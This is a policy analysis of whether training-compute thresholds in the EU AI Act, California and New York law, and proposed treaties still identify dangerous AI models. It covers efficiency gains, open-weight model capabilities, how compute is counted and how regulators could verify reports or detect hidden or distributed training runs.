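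They cite the AI Act as an example, and European legislators have since given their view some support. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and legislators acknowledged in its recitals that delays in technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

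Defenders of use-based rules can reply that most of this burden comes from documenting and assessing lawful uses in advance. Banning a particular result imposes a much lighter burden. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, has to do almost nothing to comply with a ban on fake sexual images. The recitals to the new European prohibition justify it in a similar way, as closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes.

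The reply is less convincing for broad limits on advice. A developer whose chatbot answers questions about health, law and money might have to build different filters for each state's definitions, or apply the strictest definition everywhere. Making only operators liable, as New York's bills would, doesn't remove this burden, because a hospital liable for a rented chatbot will probably insist that the developer supply the filters.

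## Does training compute still identify the most dangerous models?

Rules on content and advice can apply to models of any size, but a compute threshold makes sense only if the dangerous models are mostly the ones that took a lot of compute to train. A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model that took little compute or by catching a harmless one that took a lot.

An older model can exceed the European threshold while a more capable newer one falls below it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the threshold. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025, is 4.2 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what a model can do, GPT-4 scores 126 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146. That 20-point gap is large, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only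 about 8 points apart. The scores do not show that either model is dangerous, but if GPT-4 is capable enough to justify the European duties, so is DeepSeek-V3.2.

When regulators use a compute threshold to choose which models to test further, missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than flagging a harmless one. Later tests won't catch the missed model unless officials can also select models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

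### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations by improving the network's design, the training method and the data (for example, removing duplicates). Each improvement lets later developers match older models with a smaller training run.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, gives estimates of this progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

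Estimates based on newer models' benchmark scores are higher, at a factor of about 6 a year and, in a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, 16 to 60. Scher, who led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, estimated how much less compute a developer needs to match an earlier model's score. His figure therefore includes the advantages of following another model, such as training on its answers. A few unusually efficient models can also change the result a lot.

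Comparisons between individual models can be unreliable. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 both score about 142, but their estimated training compute is 3.3 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^24 operations respectively, an eightfold difference. If three months of progress explained all of it, the compute needed to reach a given score would be falling more than 4,000-fold a year. Much of the difference must reflect how the two companies work, or errors in the estimates. A separate Epoch AI list gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

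Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, which is California's threshold. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will be 10^26 / r^t after t years.

| Fall per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
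| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could reach the same ability two years later with a ninth of the compute, which is well below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. At 16 times a year, the training run would also fall below MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 and would cost about $270,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, down from $70 million at the start. MIRI based its ceiling on a rate near the bottom of the range.

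These calculations assume that past average rates of progress will continue, but progress may slow. The estimates also measure general performance, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly. The largest developers can use more efficient methods to build still stronger models, so the strongest models may continue to come from the largest training runs even as any fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

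### Adding ability outside the main run

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They also thought that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome.

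Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. In September 2025, researchers at Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. They thought OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought a better return than another enormous pretraining run. They expected this to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute. Epoch AI's published figures for the two models are too uncertain to confirm which took more. But if the explanation is right, a rule that counts only pretraining leaves out the part of training that was growing fastest.

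The European Union's approach is broader, with a recital in the AI Act that includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in a model's training compute total. This better matches how companies now build models, though it gives them more to measure and dispute.

A developer can also start from somebody else's model. The ways Ansari lists to stay below a threshold include fine-tuning, expanding or reusing parts of a smaller existing model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on examples of hacking may add very little compute. A law could count the original developer's compute as well, but it would then cover thousands of people who had made small changes to a large model.

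Distillation causes a similar problem, because the new model benefits from a stronger model's training without repeating it. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from one above the threshold. The final version of the Act follows California's law more closely, and it is unclear whether it kept this clause. To tell whether such a clause covered its model, a developer that had collected answers from a rival's model would need to know how much compute the rival had used, which the rival may not have published. Distillation helps other developers catch up, but somebody has to build the stronger model first.

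More inference compute can increase a model's ability without further training. If a model finds a working attack on a program in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and about 95% in 300. An attacker can run each attempt to see whether it works, so failures waste only time and money. Repeated attempts are much less useful to someone designing a pathogen, who would have to make and test each candidate in a laboratory.

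A model can also reason for longer before it answers, or work inside software that gives it tools, a memory and chances to correct its mistakes. Ansari calls such software scaffolding and thinks it can contribute as much to an agent's ability as the model does. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model used enough inference. These figures are illustrative, and the real saving will vary a lot between tasks.

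Barnett points out that inference on a dangerous scale might require a large cluster, which a government could already be monitoring. Such monitoring would help with the most demanding uses, but some attacks are cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A government that watched only large clusters would be unlikely to notice a job of that size.

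### A biological model

Biology needs a separate test, because the most worrying models there may be specialised tools. ESM3 is a language model for proteins. Its developers reported training it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. They used it to design a fluorescent protein that differs considerably from known natural ones. Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

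ESM3's success in designing a harmless glowing protein doesn't show that it could design a toxin, and the amount of compute used to train it gives officials little help in deciding whether it could. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have little evidence on how biological models improve with scale. The revoked US order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, would have caught ESM3 along with any harmless biological model trained with as much compute. An inspector would probably learn more by asking whether the training data included dangerous viruses.

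Lowering the general thresholds would not solve this problem. The European and Californian definitions cover only models meant for a wide range of tasks, so a specialised protein model could fall outside them at any size.

### Where open-weight models fall

Some older open-weight models are above the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Most of the newer open-weight models with estimates in Epoch AI's comparison took less compute, though several match or approach the performance of closed models that took far more.

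| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute and confidence | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10^24, likely | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24, confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24, likely | 146.5 |
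| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24, likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24, likely | 148.2 |

All five open-weight models in the table used less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4, which by these estimates took 86 times as much compute. GPT-5 scores slightly higher than both and may have been below California's threshold. The index scores have wide margins of error and the compute estimates for the two closed models are speculative, so the exact order doesn't mean much. But the error in Grok 4's estimate would have to be very large to remove the compute gap with Kimi K2.5.

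DeepSeek V4, a newer open-weight model, is close enough to the European threshold for the method of counting to matter. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and token:

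6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations.

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 6% below the threshold. If "more than 32 trillion" tokens meant 35 trillion, the model would be above it. Later training could also push it above the threshold, since Heim and Koessler found that such training sometimes added more than 6%. Under any of these estimates, V4-Pro used only about a tenth of the compute at which California's law applies.

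Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Hacking tests measure danger more directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI used its own cyber index to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

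A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The lag also doesn't show how much compute was used to train the open-weight models. It is unclear whether GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 fall above or below 10^25. V4-Pro is a rare case with evidence of both compute and capability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that it too matched older closed systems in AISI's tests. A model close to the European threshold, and far below the Californian one, can therefore have hacking abilities that only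 leading closed models had several months earlier.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024, when she led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a shorter version for policymakers. It accepts that thresholds work where the measured quantity is clearly related to harm, as birth weight is in medicine. It argues that AI lacks such a clear relationship both between compute and ability and between ability and risk.

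Better data, new designs and later training can all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. Cohere cites Llama-3 8B, which outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B, as evidence that larger models aren't always better. But 8B and 180B refer to billions of parameters, not training compute, and a developer can train a small model on far more data. Epoch AI found that data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Comparisons by size therefore exaggerate the case against screening by compute, although the estimates for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 support that case without relying on size.

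The second part of the argument is that a model's danger depends on how people use it. A system that summarises patients' notes can do more harm than one that searches a historical archive, even if both run on the same model. Cohere compares counting operations to judging an electrical danger by wattage alone, without asking whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a loose live wire. It also points out that models covering many languages tend to need more compute, so a harmless translation model might cross a threshold because it handles so many.

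Heim and Koessler would agree with much of this, because they want to use compute only as a first filter. They regard efficiency improvements as natural progress rather than evasion, and expect compute to become a worse guide to risk only gradually, if at all. They doubt that later training would let a model catch up with models trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

The newer evidence supports Hooker on fixed thresholds. Several recent models below 10^25 are more capable than GPT-4, which was above it, and Kimi K2.5 seems to have overcome a compute gap of nearly two orders of magnitude. Later training alone may not explain that, but a regulator has to deal with the combined effect of every improvement. This is a bigger problem for licences and ceilings than for filters. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would start licensing at 10^25, so all the open-weight models in the table could have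 been trained without a licence.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that new abilities first appear in large training runs. Closed developers with large computing budgets still lead on both general and cyber tests, and others follow some months later. Cohere's complaint that existing thresholds would catch almost no current models is out of date. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and the first model in its data above 10^26 was Grok-3, from February 2025. But the comparison table gives no compute figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the link between the newest abilities and the largest runs is partly an inference from these companies' spending.

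A compute threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to choose which new models to examine first. But falling below it is no longer a good reason to leave a model unexamined, at least for hacking risks, and for biological risks it probably never was. This weakens the case for Heim and Koessler's limited use of compute less than the case for a law that relies on compute alone to find dangerous models.

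### Fixed, revisable and frontier-relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to follow, because a company can plan a training run years ahead and know whether the law will apply. But Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers would stop training just below the threshold, leaving their models with more errors and biases. Better methods also make the models below the threshold more capable each year.

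Officials can revise a threshold, but they may be too slow. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that the US government check its threshold at least every couple of months. The FRONTIER Act would require a review only every two years. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 9 at the lowest of the estimates above, and by a factor of 256 if it fell 16-fold each year. California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the state's definition of a frontier model still reflects the technology, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

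Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold may need to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself. If software companies learn to ship security fixes within hours, for instance, a model that uses those fixes to work out attacks will be less dangerous than it is now.

A frontier-relative threshold moves automatically with the largest models. If it were set at one tenth of the largest known run, Grok 4's by current estimates, it would be 5 × 10^25, which would include GPT-5 but none of the open-weight models in the table. If the largest runs then grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would also rise fivefold, while the compute needed for a given ability would fall at least threefold on most estimates. An ability that required exactly the threshold amount at the start of the year would therefore require at most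 a fifteenth of the new threshold by the end.

A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run is useful for finding models whose abilities nobody has seen before. It is a poor way to control a known danger, because help with a pathogen doesn't become safer when a stronger model comes out. It also makes a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. A regulator could make those duties more predictable by publishing the current threshold at fixed intervals, but it would need reliable figures for the compute used in the largest run.

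Cohere would instead measure the frontier by test scores. Models in the upper percentiles on a regularly updated set of tests for capability, safety or risk would receive more scrutiny, with separate rankings for different kinds of model. This would catch an efficient model like Kimi K2.5 regardless of its training compute. But some models will always be in the top percentiles, even if all models are harmless, and a dangerous model would no longer qualify once enough others scored higher. A model's percentile also depends on which models the regulator ranks, since adding a hundred weak ones would move more of the others into the top tenth.

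These weaknesses suggest using a relative compute threshold for early notice and a fixed standard of dangerous ability for stronger duties. The fixed standard has all the difficulties of testing, but it would keep applying to an old or small model for as long as the model could do harm.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a chart of dangerous-capability results against disclosed training compute. Evaluators would have to give every model the same tests, tools and inference budget. Developers would have to report the compute used for pretraining, later training and synthetic data separately, so that readers could see whether counting compute differently changed the relationship. Biological tools would need a separate chart.

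If nearly all the first models to pass a test for dangerous capabilities were far above the threshold, and models below it took years to follow, the filter's defenders would be right. If models below it passed within a few months, the threshold would give officials little more than a short warning. The chart would also show how many models above the threshold failed every such test, and so how much unnecessary work the rule creates.

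Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In checks on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are useful for guessing which models are above 10^25 FLOP, but they can't settle whether compute still tracks performance, because they assume that it does.

AISI and CAISI already have some of the test results, and the European Commission should receive compute figures through its notification rule. But that rule covers only models above 10^25 FLOP, so a chart built from those figures would leave out the small models that the disagreement is about. For many open-weight models, the Commission could estimate the missing figures by multiplying published parameter and token counts, as was done for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

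## Can regulators count training compute and find unreported runs?

Developers of most closed models don't publish enough information to estimate the models' training compute, so officials depend on the developer's own figure. An honest company can produce that figure without much trouble. Checking it is harder when a company wants to stay below a compute threshold, and finding an unreported training run is harder still.

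### Two ways to count

For every token a language model processes in training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

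6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes the same total from Meta's technical report. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give the formula, for models that use every parameter on every token. The formula omits some arithmetic that grows with the length of the input.

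A developer can instead start from its hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. To reach 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) with H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, a developer needs

10^26 / [(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6)] ≈ 29,000 chips.

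That comes to about 70 million chip-hours.

An auditor can use one method to check the other. According to Rahman, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a company's token count implied 68 days of training but its electricity bills showed the chips running for 150, the auditor would want to know how the company had used them for the other 82 days.

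Each method depends on a number that outsiders rarely have. For a closed model, only the developer knows how many training tokens it used. Utilisation is also hard to judge from outside, and the Commission's worked examples assume 50%. Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. The Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so an inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic for an 8-bit run would count about half the true compute.

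The Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. A 30% error would not change the duties for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.

Developers must make their first estimate before the main training run begins. If it is above 10^25, they must give the Commission the figure to two significant digits and explain how they got it. If it is below, they must keep track of their compute for as long as they develop the model, and notify the Commission if the total will cross the threshold.

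### What goes into the count

Producing a model usually takes many separate computing jobs, so measuring its training compute requires deciding which jobs to include. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
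| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training a stronger model for distillation | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Reward models, which score another model's answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

These guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

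The Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so the July 2026 date is probably an error. The April date may refer to formal adoption, which was due to follow translation into all the EU's languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

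Synthetic data can greatly increase the total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model's parameters aren't updated. If a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate five trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion for training, generating them takes 4 × 10^24 operations, or 40% of the European threshold. All of it counts, because the developer had to generate all five trillion tokens to select the best trillion. If the same data were already public, none of it would count. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

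Compute used in a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if the developer discards the results, since they inform the staff but don't train the model. Compute used to generate samples that are rejected during a successful experiment does count, so an auditor would need to know why the developer discarded the data, which the logs may not record.

The Commission does not mention reinforcement learning by name in its instructions for counting compute. Compute used to adjust the model clearly counts, because the Commission includes any compute that directly updates parameters. Compute used to generate the model's practice attempts probably counts too, since the attempts resemble private synthetic data, but a developer could dispute this.

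How to count compute is clearer for merged models. If a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and averages their parameters, the merged model has a training compute of 1.2 × 10^25 operations and crosses the threshold, though neither original did.

A different rule applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rough test, a company takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can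 generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission set a high limit so that most developers could adapt existing models without these duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The one-third test can leave a model without a responsible developer. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the addition is only 31% of the original, so the company apparently doesn't have to notify anyone, and the original developer isn't responsible for what other people do to its model. The test is also a poor measure of danger, since someone can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests with far less than a third of its original compute. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could decide such cases differently.

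### Checking a report against the records

How much a developer gains by hiding a run depends on the law. Under a filter such as the European one, a company that wants to sell its model can't hide that the model exists, so it can only misstate the compute. It would have a reason to hide the whole run if the law imposed a licence or a ceiling, or if it meant to use the model only internally.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the regimes it examined has an independent technical way to verify what developers report. The paper rates 20 possible mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. In the table below, "near-term" means that a mechanism needs more engineering but no basic research, and "unbuilt" means that no working system exists. The paper doesn't rate whistleblowing, which needs no new technology.

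| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records and site inspections | Whether token counts, chip-hours and bills agree | Hardware that isn't in the records | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers | False figures and secret runs that staff know about | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Usable now |
| Cloud billing data | How many chip-hours each customer used | Chips a developer owns; work split between cloud companies | Usable now |
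| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Customers turned away by one company who go to another | Near-term |
| Power use and satellite images | Large data centres | Small sites; what the chips are computing | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip sales and trade data | Who bought chips, and some smuggling routes | Chips resold without records | Usable now; a full register is near-term |
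| Chip-location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What it is computing; many older chips | Near-term in software |
| Hardware that records workloads | How many operations a chip performed | Chips made without it | Unbuilt |

Regulators can start with company records, because a large training run leaves traces in invoices, job logs and electricity bills. But those records won't help them find a cluster that the company has left out. Periodic inspections of data centres are technically feasible, but having inspectors watch a site continuously would take a great deal of labour.

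Researchers have proposed a stronger check for runs that a company declares. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record which data it used. A verifier could then repeat short stretches of training and see whether the results matched. This would show that a declared run happened as described, but the methods still need research.

A whistleblower can report a run that doesn't appear in any records. Rahman recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects fraud whistleblowers from retaliation and pays them 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. By May 2026 the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply this approach to violations of chip export rules. It is unclear whether the House has acted on it. The bill doesn't cover secret training runs, so Rahman wants a parallel programme for those.

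A customer who used 70 million chip-hours would be obvious in a cloud company's billing data. The company could also set a warning for any customer whose total reached, say, half of what a threshold-sized run would need. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to disguise their work.

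A customer can also split a training run among several cloud companies, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Each company would then see only an ordinary customer. To catch this, the companies would have to share information about their customers, which raises commercial and privacy objections.

Until it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 also required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models. It is unclear whether any binding federal rule has replaced those requirements, or how far American proposals to require location checks on chips have advanced.

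The order's separate reporting threshold for clusters would have missed some that could carry out very large training runs. It applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. The 29,000 chips in the example above would have been exempt, though they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The developer would still have had to report the run itself.

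### Looking for the hardware

A company that owns its chips doesn't appear in cloud companies' billing records, but the chips need electricity, cooling and a building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. At that ratio, 29,000 chips would need about 29 megawatts and should be visible.

Power use doesn't show what the chips are doing, because a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as an AI training run. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Smaller runs also stand out much less. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations and drew an average of only 150 kilowatts.

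Sales records are more useful for tracing AI chips' owners than their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most chips in that last group are presumably used for ordinary commercial work. But 1% of the group would be more than 33,000 chips, enough for the example run if they were as fast as H100s. Epoch AI's separate search for buildings covered only large sites and located 15% of all the chips.

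A chip-location check would narrow this gap. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Using several servers gives a more precise location. Researchers estimate that a worldwide system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure components that might support such a check, but many older chips don't.

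An inspector who knows where a chip is still can't tell whether it is training a model, so the most ambitious proposals would build a meter into the chip. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. The chip would stop working unless a regulator renewed the circuits' authorisation. Another proposal would enclose the chip and a supervising processor in a sealed case that erases its secret keys if someone opens it.

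*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such systems, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Even if work had begun this year, regulators could not rely on them until the early 2030s. Existing chips would have no meter and could stay in use for years after that.

### Training spread over many sites

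Searching for large buildings works only if developers need them. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more, so developers put them in one place. DiLoCo, a newer family of methods, needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the other sites a compressed summary of the changes. The sites average these summaries and continue training from the result.

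Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate whether someone could use these methods to evade MIRI's draft treaty, which would require registration of any cluster faster than 16 H100s. He imagines a rich developer whose sites all stay below that limit and have only a household-speed internet connection of 100 megabits per second. The developer has about two years, and a regulator is looking for the sites during that time.

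| Computation achieved, after losses from spreading the work | Sites | Cost of hardware | Size of an efficient single-site run giving an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The cost rises much faster than the compute because averaging the work of many sites wastes a growing share of the compute. A small site also has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. At the top of the table, a developer would spend $3.8 billion and get a model that an ordinary data centre could match with about a fifth of the compute. Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold, but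 a model that exceeds a threshold this way isn't as good as those the threshold normally catches.

The estimates for large runs are also uncertain. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman based his efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more copies. He thinks his assumptions about efficiency are mostly pessimistic, and new methods may do better. But he also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, which would be hard to collect, and that all the sites finish their work at the same time.

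Rahman's scenario also depends on a two-year training run. He assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress so much that a model would still be worth having after that long. At today's pace, he calculates, a run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. He argues that even six-month runs would cross the relevant thresholds. But the 34 sites in the table need two years to reach 10^25. In six months they would do about a quarter of the work, so the developer would need at least four times as many sites.

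A dishonest company could evade current law without spreading out its training. The European and Californian thresholds apply to models, and neither law requires owners to register their clusters, so the company could train in an ordinary data centre and understate the compute it used. Spreading out the work becomes attractive only if governments start to register and inspect large clusters, as the stricter proposals require.

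MIRI's treaty would already forbid this kind of distributed training, but proving that scattered chips are working together is difficult. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, since internet providers can't read encrypted data and the amount of traffic needn't be unusual. Slowing everyone's connection would work better against private developers. At 10 megabits per second, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But slower connections would be an extreme burden on everyone else, and people with that much money could get faster ones anyway.

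He recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site hold a larger model and waste less of its work. His rule would cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it was slower than 16 H100s. The developer would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more. A typical eight-chip server has half that much memory, so the rule would not affect most research groups.

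The memory rule helps least against the cheapest violation. Rahman's two-site run already uses clusters of 16 H100s, which would stay within the new limit, so exceeding MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 would still cost about $1.6 million. A regulator would have to rely on a chip register, informants or luck to find such a small operation. Larger operations are easier to detect because people have to buy, install and repair equipment at hundreds of sites, and any of them might report it. Rahman also expects financial investigators to notice private purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

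### Honest firms, dishonest firms and hostile states

Regulators can easily verify the training compute of a large firm that wants to comply, because the firm can give an inspector two independent estimates and the records behind them. Most of the work is deciding which compute counts, and this seldom affects the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about fifty times the European threshold, so no plausible argument about synthetic data would bring it below the threshold.

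Under-reporting is moderately hard to detect, and the difficulty depends mostly on how much compute the firm wants to hide. A firm whose true figure is 1.1 × 10^25 could assume 36% utilisation instead of 40% and report 9.9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold of 10^25. An auditor would struggle to show that this was dishonest, because the difference is well within the Commission's margin of error. If the true figure were 4 × 10^25, the firm would have to hide three quarters of its chip-hours, and its bills, its logs or any of many employees could reveal the lie. Regulators could catch most large lies with existing methods if they have the right to see the records and use it. If a company fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can impose the duties itself and fine the company.

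Metering hardware would probably be good enough for firms of this kind if somebody built it. A company is more likely to exploit weak software than to open its chips and alter the circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance.

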